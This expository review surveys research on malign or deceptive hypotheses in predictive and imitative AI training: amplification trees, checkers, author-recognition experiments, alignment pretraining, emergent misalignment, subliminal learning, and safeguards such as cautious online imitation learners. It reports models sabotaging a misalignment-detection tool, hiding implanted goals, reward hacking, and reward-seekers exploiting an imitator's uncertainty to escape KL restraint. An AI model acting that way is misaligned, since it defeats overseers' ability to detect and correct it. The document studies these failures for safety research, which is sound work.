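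| How nodes fail | At least one corrupt node among 781 | With a vote of three copies at each node |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 7.5% | 0.002% |
| Only on one topic in 100, where each node fails 1% of the time | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| All together | 0.01% | 0.01% |

When all the nodes fail together, a corrupt tree is about 750 times less likely than when they fail independently, but it is harder to detect because every node gives a corrupt answer and every vote confirms that answer. The nodes below the top are copies of one model, so correlated failures are much more likely among them than among separate people. Using models with different training data, or occasionally replacing a copy with an unaided person, would make the checks more independent.

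Voting can also make corruption more likely. If one kind of question corrupts each copy 60% of the time, at least two of three copies will be corrupt 65% of the time. Voting therefore reduces failures that are rare on every question but amplifies those that a particular question reliably triggers. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection to Christiano's scheme.

Christiano's scheme also requires honest copies to recognise good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the honest copies can't agree on a good one, voting may never reduce the failure rate below 1%. The copies must have similar abilities, too. In a discussion between two people and a malicious superintelligence, he expects the superintelligence to have far more influence than its single vote would give it. If one copy predicts a superintelligent author and the others predict ordinary people,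 their influence could be similarly unequal, although the model's own abilities limit how well it can imitate that author.

These calculations treat corruption as an accident, but a hostile agent could also try to spread it. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. It proposes combining many agents into a group that breaks a large question into simpler pieces, which is meant to make the group harder to attack than any one agent. The hope is that no agent in the group has to read a message complex enough to contain an attack.

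This protection may conflict with the instructions Hubinger relies on. A commenter on his 2020 post argued that people who see only very small messages might be able to do complex work only by executing arbitrary programs step by step, something Hubinger wants to forbid. Hubinger thinks the people in the tree need to see large inputs, and doubts they could achieve much with small ones. But larger inputs leave more room for misleading arguments, blackmail and other attacks that one corrupted member could pass on to the rest.

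*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) predicts that AI systems that help train or check other systems will also be vulnerable. It rates the trained system's ability to exploit its helpers as high in imitative amplification and medium in ordinary imitation learning. Ordinary imitation also gives the system little incentive to exploit them. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that adding AI help to imitation creates an opportunity for exploitation that imitating people alone does not.

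### Hostile reasoning in a tree of people

Removing AI from the deliberation might not be enough to prevent hostile reasoning. In a 2019 post, Christiano considered whether such reasoning could arise in HCH, which consists only of people. In a tree of $10^{100}$ people, ideas that get people to repeat them would have a great many chances to spread and change. Selection among these ideas could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans, so it could produce something dangerous that no individual intended.

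In a related discussion of HCH, a commenter compared these ideas to attractors, which are states that a system returns to after a small disturbance. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would spread poorly, because a slightly wrong copy might not work. An idea that people naturally correct when they hear it garbled would last much longer. Nobody would have to design such an idea, because people's natural tendencies would lead them to it.

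Christiano proposed using HCH to check its own work. The procedure, as Shah summarises it, has four steps:

1. HCH answers a question and keeps a transcript of all the sub-questions and answers.
2. A filtered version of HCH looks for the best argument that the transcript contains a problem.
3. The filtered version then judges whether the transcript really is problematic in light of that argument. It repeats the check three times, and the majority decides.
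4. If the transcript fails, the system returns a blank symbol instead of the answer.

The filtered version puts its own sub-answers through the same filter. This works only if the filtered version is "universal", which roughly means that people would trust its beliefs over those of any computation it checks. For example, suppose a model writes a story by copying from an obscure book. An ordinary overseer might not find the book, but a universal one would have all the information the model had, including the story's source. Similarly, if hostile reasoning contains information about why its attack on HCH would succeed, a universal checker would have that information too.

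Checking takes more work than answering, which gives the checker more chances to go wrong. Suppose an ordinary computation becomes hostile with probability $\varepsilon$ and the checker is $k$ times as large, so that it fails with probability about $k\varepsilon$. If the three checks fail independently, a majority of them fails with probability about $3k^2\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01% and the checker is ten times as large, the probability of a majority failing is about 0.0003%, compared with 0.01% for an unchecked answer. With a checker 100 times as large, it is about 0.03%, which is worse than not checking.

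The estimate again depends on the three checks failing independently. Shah noted that the harder case is a particular input with a very high chance of causing failure, because all three checks might fail on it. He said that he didn't understand the proposal well and wanted a concrete example of hostile reasoning in a tree whose members see only inputs that are safe for them. He also pointed out that the definition of universality doesn't exclude convincing but invalid arguments, so people might trust the checker over everything else and still be wrong.

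According to a later explanation written under Hubinger's guidance, the filter barely exists yet because nobody has defined what counts as a useful check or a problematic answer. One commenter asked how it would be better than telling human overseers to be cautious about anything that might go wrong. In theory, a universal checker would find dangers that people miss. But nobody has shown how to build one, so the proposal so far only describes what a solution would have to do.

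Hubinger also considers using the assisted person to inspect the model during training. A commenter asked whether a new model might weaken these inspections, since the inspector relies on that model for help. Having people inspect the model without its help would avoid this but slow training.

Hubinger found another gap in universality. A model might search for ways to betray its overseers, and training might then compress the results into something like a table of fixed responses. A table has no beliefs about betrayal for a checker to discover, so the finished model could pass inspection even though its responses came from a hostile search. He concluded that the checker has to understand the final model and the entire training process, which in imitative amplification means every earlier round.

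## What experiments on language models show

The argument about predictive models makes several assumptions that researchers can check. It assumes that a model works out who probably wrote a text and continues it as that author would. It also assumes that what the model has read about AI affects how it expects an AI to behave. Finally, it assumes that if an assistant has a hostile goal, training another model on its answers can pass on some trace of that goal. Experiments now provide evidence on each assumption, but not on civilisations inside the universal prior, because nobody can run Solomonoff induction.

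### Whether models recognise AI authors

The GPT-3.5 output that credited "an AI writer" in 2023 is weak evidence because it was a single sample. When Hubinger and colleagues later reran the prompt, still with randomness turned off, the model wrote something different.

Models did badly on a more systematic test two years later. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, showed ten language models 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones, and asked which of the ten had written each. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those two families had written 40% of the texts.

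The models' written reasoning often associated good prose with GPT and Claude, which it described as the best models. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictive model will infer from strong work that an AI wrote it, but in these experiments that inference was mostly wrong. The models' information about which AIs exist was also out of date. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet.

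Models have since become much better at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested 72 models released since July 2024. For each of 860 documents, a model had to say whether a person or an AI had written the prose, and whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best models of late 2026 got both right 91% of the time. On a larger set of 9,687 documents by people, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly attributed the prose to an AI only once.

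The best models can also identify which company's model wrote a text. Without a list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Identifying the exact model is much harder. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. A hostile AI that doesn't exist yet would be even less familiar to a predictor, which might correctly infer that an AI had written a text but still have to infer that AI's character from older examples.

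One proposed way to keep a model from predicting a hostile AI is to set the prompt in the past, and Desai and colleagues report two results that bear on it. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used this argument on text that an AI had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%, so an old date can mislead a model. But style and content mostly outweighed the date. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 and two other leading models each changed at most four verdicts, no more than when they were asked the same question twice.

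Another remedy is to filter AI-written text out of the training data, but a superintelligence might evade the filter by having people write up its ideas. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised that the ideas came from an AI 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30% of the time. A good enough filter might therefore catch some of this text, at least if the AI behind it wasn't trying to hide.

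### What a model represents and what it answers

A model can have information about who wrote a text and still answer wrongly when asked. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a predictor into an assistant. The models read German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, including half-disguised AI versions. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and the models often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. On average, assistant training made the answers worse.

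Larger models also failed on the chat messages. In pilot work, none of four commercial models labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, although two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the messages. Desai and colleagues' much better results don't contradict this, because their documents averaged about 750 words, while Laubrock cut each message to 25 words and had revised some to sound less like an AI. Newer models also did much better than older ones in Desai and colleagues' tests.

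Laubrock then trained one small model on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. The model's answers improved on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on the chats, while its internal representation of the texts changed little. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's answers to learn who it infers the author to be.

Laubrock also checked whether the models weigh prior probabilities as Bayes' rule requires, which the calculations about deceptive authors assume. He told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Under Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16 for every text. The base models raised the odds by less, and most of the tuned models raised them by more. A real model's probability of a deceptive author could therefore differ considerably from the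 calculated one, even if its baseline probability were known.

### From recognising an author to continuing the text

In these tests, a model answers questions about an author, but the danger comes from what the model writes next, and there is much less evidence about that. The most direct evidence comes from a study of how confidently models continue text by different authors. The study measures confidence by entropy, which is the expected log loss of the model's next prediction, calculated from its own probabilities. Low entropy means high confidence.

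Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B read answers to 20 prompts, some its own and some from four other tuned models. Its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers. When they repeated the test with all five models, each was most confident on its own text. The untuned Llama showed almost no difference on the same answers.

The effect was roughly absent in models with 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, has public versions from each stage of its training. The effect first appeared in the version trained on example conversations, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After later stages, it also appeared when the text was elsewhere.

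So a tuned model's predictions do depend on the author, at least when the author is the model itself. This doesn't require any reasoning about who wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how improbable the model had rated the latest word, and a model usually rates its own words as more probable. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers insert an opinion into a model's own turn that contradicts its usual preference, the model often goes back to that preference. This is evidence that tuned models don't simply follow whatever text they receive.

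Models also sometimes take on another model's identity. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a company that had not made them. In adversarial tests in *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified themselves mostly claimed to be from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Leading questions make this easier. When researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash whether it was Claude, it typically said yes and that Anthropic had trained it, according to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025).

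One would expect these confusions if a model infers its identity from its training data and the prompt, since both contain a lot of text by and about the best-known assistants. But a model that gives its name as Claude may only be repeating a common sentence. None of the three studies establishes that such a model then makes the choices Claude would make.

### Whether text about misaligned AI makes models misaligned

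According to the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues' account of AI assistants, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, anything the model learns about the Assistant, even from plain statements of fact, should affect its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German.

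In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss whether Claude engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The documents contained no demonstrations of it, but the models' reward hacking increased or decreased depending on what the documents said about Claude. The researchers present this as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

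The most thorough test is *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the text about AI. Fine-tuning studies can't isolate the effect of internet text because they start from a model already trained on it.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI and unfavourable depictions of other intelligent non-humans, replacing about 9% of the data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

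The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make that successor loyal to the assistant's values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any assistant training.

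| Training text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing ordinary text about AI lowered the models' share of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points. Adding text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to other situations. Adding more text about misaligned AI had a small effect that was limited to the original situations.

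All four models then went through the same assistant training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI still made the misaligned choice less often than the model trained on ordinary text (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, so bad examples don't always produce a worse model. This is possibly because a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. When documents about misaligned AI were added only late in training, some of the increase in misaligned choices survived the assistant training.

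Timing also affects how much training this method requires. Adding documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after assistant training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These results suggest that making a benign AI a likely author is a better response to the argument about deceptive authors than hiding information about AI from the model. But a deceptive AI would also choose the aligned answer in this kind of test, so a low misalignment score, like a high reward, can't distinguish an aligned AI from a deceptive one. The models are also small, each condition had only one training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a long task. The researchers also did not use reinforcement learning, which now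 makes up much of a leading model's training.

A more deliberate version of the idea writes the assistant's character into the training data from the start. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a generator with a written constitution annotates ordinary documents with short first-person reflections. The same special marker precedes each reflection and, later, the assistant's replies. The hope is that later training will attach the assistant to this character instead of assembling a new one from the AIs described in the training data.

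### Whether narrow training changes the whole character

Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can change its behavior on other tasks. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

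Marks and colleagues explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned as inference about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant would insert a security flaw half the time, and a careful one would do so by accident one time in 1,000. A single flawed program then raises the probability of malice to about 83%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it and the probability would stay at 1%. Consistent with this, experiments find that the model doesn't become broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting.

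The calculation has the same form as the one for deceptive authors, with training examples in place of an unlikely prompt. It doesn't show that networks perform such a calculation, but studies of their internal activity give the explanation some support. Miles Wang and colleagues looked for features, meaning recurring patterns of activity, that grew stronger in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The feature with the most control over the misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. Marks and colleagues conclude that the training led the model to act as a type of character it had already learned.

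The helpful Assistant seems to have similar origins. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists before assistant training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. Researchers have also found features that exist only after assistant training, but in one comparison these made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that features that carry over may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this evidence in favour of their own account.

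Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found another sign that the outcome depends on what the model had already learned. The model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules on one narrow task, and none of the strong runs learned the task equally well while staying better aligned overall. Better starting data may not prevent the problem either. Tice and colleagues report that their documents about aligned AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

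Something similar can arise without anyone choosing bad examples. Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that this model produced a weakened tool when asked to build one for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model appear aligned in conversation, but it was still misaligned when programming. Such a model would be a poor assistant for inspecting its successor, and conversations with it would give little warning of this.

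### Whether imitation passes on traits that readers can't see

Readers could in principle spot insecure code, but a trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it. In experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model in its prompt that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a student model on these numbers, and it sometimes came to favour cats too, even though the data never mentioned them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

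The effect may depend on two conditions. Cloud and colleagues found that it generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Imitative amplification would probably meet this condition, since trainers would be likely to build each round's model from the same base as the last. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network fixed. If that is right, trainers who update the whole network might avoid it. However, some of the original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that works.

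*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested whether student models reveal a trait that their teacher hides. Researchers implanted a hidden quirk in each of 14 teacher models, trained students on the teachers' outputs, and compared how often teachers and students admitted to the quirk. When asked directly, the teachers confessed 22% of the time on average, while the students' rates peaked at an average of 65%. With a prompt that encouraged honesty, the averages were 7% for teachers and 40% for students. To check that imitation doesn't produce false confessions, the researchers also trained a student on a teacher without a quirk. This student appeared to confess noticeably often to only two of the 14 quirks, at a rate of 16.5% for each.

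These students picked up information about the quirk more readily than the habit of concealing it. If the same holds for dangerous goals, each round of imitation would pass on some of those goals but also make them easier to detect. Trainers could then train a student to imitate a suspect model and question the student. But researchers had implanted these quirks, and a model that worked out for itself why it should hide a goal might pass on the concealment too.

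Visible habits can apparently pass between models from different companies. Desai and colleagues found that three leading models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts by an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the change. The three models might have defaulted to a familiar name for an unfamiliar model, but they also identified the same dry wit in K3's writing as in Claude's, and far less of it in earlier Kimi models. Even if K3 did copy Claude's style, that would be weak evidence that models can copy each other's goals.

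### A simulated author who knows about its readers

In each of these experiments, a model recognises an author, adopts a character or picks up a trait. The deceptive author that Hubinger and colleagues describe would choose its words to influence people who may be reading a prediction of its text. No experiment described here tests whether a language model can simulate such an author, or would do so without being asked.

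Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes its decisions by having a model predict an interview with Bill Gates. The questions might make it obvious to the simulated Gates that someone is using his answers to run a company, and he might conclude that he is in a simulation. The researchers don't know how he would react, or whether the model would simulate him noticing at all.

As a less exotic first test, researchers could give a model two versions of a document by an author with a known agenda. The versions would be identical except that in one, the author has reason to think that people will read a model's prediction of the text. If the predicted text were more manipulative in that version, in a way that served the author's agenda, this would be the first direct evidence for this step of the argument.

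## Learners built to withstand malign hypotheses

Careful conditioning doesn't change a predictor's prior, so malign hypotheses keep whatever weight they had. Some researchers propose changing the learner instead, by letting it act only where competing hypotheses agree, giving it a different prior, or separating what simulated agents say from its own answers.

### Acting only where plausible models agree

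Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that imitates a person, called the demonstrator, who remains available for questions. The learner has a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. At every step, it does four things:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
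3. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action.
4. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

The designers set $\alpha$, and a smaller value keeps more models. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability that model $\pi$ gives to action $a$, then

$$P(\text{take } a \text{ unaided})=\min_{\pi\ \text{kept}}\pi(a)\qquad P(\text{ask})=1-\sum_a \min_{\pi\ \text{kept}}\pi(a)$$

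Suppose an engineer approves or rejects bridge designs, and the learner has three models of her. Simulators control the model with the most weight, which has predicted her perfectly so far. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the learner keeps all three models.

| Model | Weight | Ordinary design: approve, reject | Critical design: approve, reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 80% | 90%, 10% | 100%, 0% |
| Roughly right | 15% | 80%, 20% | 10%, 90% |
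| True | 5% | 90%, 10% | 0%, 100% |
| **Learner unaided** | | **80%, 10%** | **0%, 0%** |
| **Learner asks** | | **10%** | **100%** |

A standard Bayesian predictor would average the three models and approve the critical design with 81.5% probability. This learner instead asks the engineer, who rejects the design. The malign model assigned that answer zero probability, so its weight falls to zero, and the true model's weight rises from 5% to 27%.

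As long as the learner keeps the true model, it never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the engineer would. A malign model can't force an action, but it can gain some influence by blocking one. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to choose steel or timber, and the malign model gives timber 100%. The learner then chooses timber unaided half the time and otherwise asks the engineer. She picks timber in half of those cases, so the total probability of timber rises from 50% to 75%. The first time she picks steel, the malign model is ruled out because it gave steel no chance. In replies to comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the method, Cohen describes this kind of influence as one of the few options left to a malign model. Another is to wait in case the operators raise $\alpha$.

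Raising $\alpha$ would be dangerous. If it were 0.1, the learner in the example would drop the true model and approve the critical design unaided 10% of the time.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the learner keeps this model at every step, forever, with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The true model can drop out only if its weight falls below $\alpha$. When the data come from the demonstrator, the reciprocal of that weight never rises on average. If the true model starts with weight $w$, this reciprocal is a positive quantity that starts at $1/w$, so it has at most an $\alpha/w$ chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. For a starting weight of one in 1,000 and an $\alpha$ of one in a million, the chance of ever losing the true model is at most 0.1%.

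The learner must have the true model on its list, and the designers must set $\alpha$ well below that model's weight, which they can only guess. Cohen and colleagues call these the main weaknesses of their results. A commenter on the announcement gave an example in which $\alpha$ is too large. Suppose ten billion models have equal weight and all but the true one are malign. With $\alpha$ at one in 10,000, the learner keeps only 10,000 models and almost certainly drops the true one. The malign models could then agree on actions that kill the demonstrator, leaving no one to answer the learner's questions.

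Unlike earlier theory, this theory doesn't require a world that resets after mistakes, so it covers a learner that has to live with the consequences. A further theorem limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout. It assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it, and that the learner has kept the true model.

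That limit is extremely loose. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the learner on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. The learner had about half a million models of her, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem would limit the chance of an event over the whole run only if the travel agent's own chance of causing it was below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. In practice, the theorem therefore covers only things the demonstrator would essentially never do, but those include the catastrophes that matter most here.

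### How often the learner has to ask

In the simulation, the learner asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Clients made a request in about three steps out of eight, so the learner asked about 4% of the requests. The theorem promises far less. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

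$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3\le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Questions must become rarer over time, but with the simulation's numbers the right-hand side of the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$. The paper leaves open whether a better proof could improve the bound.

A commenter on the announcement described a case in which the learner can't avoid asking many questions. Suppose there are a million models, one true and the rest malign, and each malign model's prediction differs from all the others at a different one of a million decisions. The learner can't tell whether the dissenting model is the true one, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as the reciprocal of the true model's weight, and that weight could be extremely small for a detailed model of a person.

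Cohen answered that early observations would eliminate most models quickly, because few wrong models would predict a given paragraph of text correctly. The number of questions the demonstrator would still have to answer would depend on the ratio between the weights of malign models and the true one. If many malign models deviate at the same moment, one question eliminates them all. If they spread their deviations out, the demonstrator would eventually stop answering, but the benefit would go to the malign models that deviate later, so no model has a reason to deviate first.

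The commenter still objected that if there were more competent malign models than questions the demonstrator would answer, the models could pick moments when the learner was unlikely to ask. Cohen replied that a deviation by any model the learner has kept triggers a question, so the learner doesn't decide in advance when to ask. This answers the objection as long as the demonstrator keeps answering, but it doesn't limit how many answers the learner will need.

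Another participant sketched a cheaper method for a simplified case with two actions and predictable people. Suppose malign models together hold at most $\varepsilon$ of the prior weight, and the true model holds at least $\delta$. The learner acts when one answer's weight exceeds the other's by more than $\varepsilon$, or when no surviving model supports the other answer, and otherwise asks. The number of questions is then roughly

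$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in 1,000 and $\delta$ at one in a million, that is about 1,000 questions. For people whose choices are partly random, the first commenter expected the ratio to be squared, giving about a million. If malign models outweigh the true one by 100 bits, even the unsquared ratio is about $10^{30}$.

### Computing many hypotheses at once

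The learner also has to run all the models it keeps. Training a neural network is more like finding one good hypothesis than tracking many, so the first commenter thought that running the alternatives could multiply the computation needed for each answer by $\varepsilon/\delta$. Hubinger added that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, so a group of them could agree on a wrong answer. The theorem prevents this by assuming that the group includes the true model, but training several networks doesn't ensure that it does.

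Participants suggested ways to find real alternatives. For each prediction, developers could train a second network to give the opposite answer and compare how easily the two networks learn. If the opposite answer fits the data almost as well, the system should request the correct answer. Nobody had shown that this would work reliably.

The method would not stop a malign hypothesis that acted through the physical side effects of running it, such as electrical interference, rather than through its predictions. One participant thought the best known defence was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Asking for help can also be unsafe if many AI systems stop at once and leave people with urgent decisions to make.

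The method also can't stop corruption from passing between rounds of imitative amplification, because the true model of the assisted person would include that corruption. In the discussion, Cohen expected that the error bounds for successive rounds could be combined, but that they would grow.

### When malign hypotheses far outweigh the truth

Kosoy doubts that any workable margin would be wide enough. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, someone suggested that an AI could stop and ask whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped for every slight conflict would always be stopped. If it ignores small conflicts, the malign hypotheses outweigh the true one, because a Cartesian learner may assign them astronomically higher probability.

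Another participant estimated that such methods fail once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the true hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. If the gap were 100 bits, the online imitation learner would need an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-30}$. It would then keep nearly every model within 100 bits of the leading one and could act only where they all agreed. The theorem would still hold, but the learner might spend most of its time making queries.

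Whether the gap is that large is the same question as in the earlier dispute about program lengths. Cohen's best guess is that the true model is simpler. The opposing view is that a hundred bits is a tiny difference between models that might each be a trillion bits long. Kosoy hopes that infra-Bayesian physicalism would shrink the gap enough for margins to work. The participant who proposed the 30-bit figure doubted this, because simulators would still benefit from importance weighting.

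### Choosing a less exploitable prior

If no margin is wide enough, designers could try to reduce the weight of malign hypotheses directly. By Xu's estimates, using precise historical data to choose the universal machine would remove the 20 to 30 bits that simulators gain by concentrating on favourable versions of the prior, but not the 10 bits they gain by concentrating on important decisions.

But simulators whose program has correctly predicted a long stretch of camera data have already reproduced a lot of history, so they may also be able to work out which machine was chosen. Randomising the machine also does little against simulators who share our physics, because their program and the true one use the same laws, so a different machine would lengthen or shorten both together.

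A participant in the discussion of the online learner proposed a prior that gives every hypothesis only a small penalty for its output rule. The learner would draw a program as usual, then pass its output through a randomly chosen finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of internal states. The true hypothesis could use the automaton to turn raw physics into camera data, so simulators would gain much less by offering a simpler output rule. Another participant worried that malign hypotheses could exploit the extra complexity this prior allows in some other way, and that an attacker could use any gap in a prior written by hand.

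Christiano's proposal, learning the prior, takes the prior from human judgement instead. A system searches for a set of written background beliefs, $z$, that people find plausible and that would help them predict the data. With questions $x_i$ and known answers $y_i$, it looks for the $z$ that maximises

$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i \log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

where $P_H$ stands for probabilities that people assign. A person, or a model trained to imitate one, then uses $z$ to answer new questions.

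For example, two sets of notes might explain a thousand bridge inspections equally well. Both include the rule that rust weakens steel, but the second adds an exception: rust becomes harmless on the day of a particular vote. A program prior might penalize the exception by only a few bits, but an engineer would find it absurd and might give the second set a billionth of the first set's probability, a penalty of 30 bits. A hypothesis about simulators would also have to seem plausible to her to avoid a large penalty.

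*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the method's aim as getting the answers a person would give if they had learnt from all the model's data. It also warns that the method has enough serious open questions to be more a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior* likewise treats the idea as instructive rather than a complete plan for alignment.

The hardest part is scale, because notes that captured everything a large model learns would be too long for anyone to read. People would need AI help to judge them, so the method would depend on amplification being safe. The search could also find notes that are persuasive rather than informative. And if networks replace the human judges, the networks' priors would still affect the answers wherever there were no human examples.

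### Why an imitator may not restrain a reward-seeker

Developers who train a system to earn reward can also restrain it by penalising it for moving away from a predictor's behaviour. They usually measure the distance with KL divergence, which is how much evidence the system's actions are expected to give that they came from the system and not the predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint can fail when the predictor is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people.

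Part of the problem is that divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The imitator loses only about 0.0145 bits per decision in predicting the person, so it scores very well in training. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

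The main theorem concerns new situations. Let $U$ be the reward the system seeks, $E$ an event that has not happened before, $v$ a level of reward just short of the maximum, and $\xi$ the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. After $E$ occurs, some policy earns more than $v$ while its total divergence from the imitator is at most about

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d$$

bits. As before, $K$ is the length of the shortest description, and $d$ is a constant for a small amount of fixed code.

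To prove this, take any hypothesis about the trusted people and add code that follows it until $E$ happens, then switches to seeking reward. The new hypothesis is $\Delta$ bits longer and has made the same predictions so far, so it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. If $\Delta$ is 20, the imitator gives about a millionth of its weight to the possibility that the people start seeking reward after $E$. A system trained for reward can find that possibility, incur the 20-bit penalty once, and pursue reward from then on.

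This hypothesis has the same structure as a malign program that predicts well until a chosen moment, but no simulators have to choose the moment, because the reward-seeking system itself exploits the imitator's uncertainty. More demonstrations make new events harder to describe, but this barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

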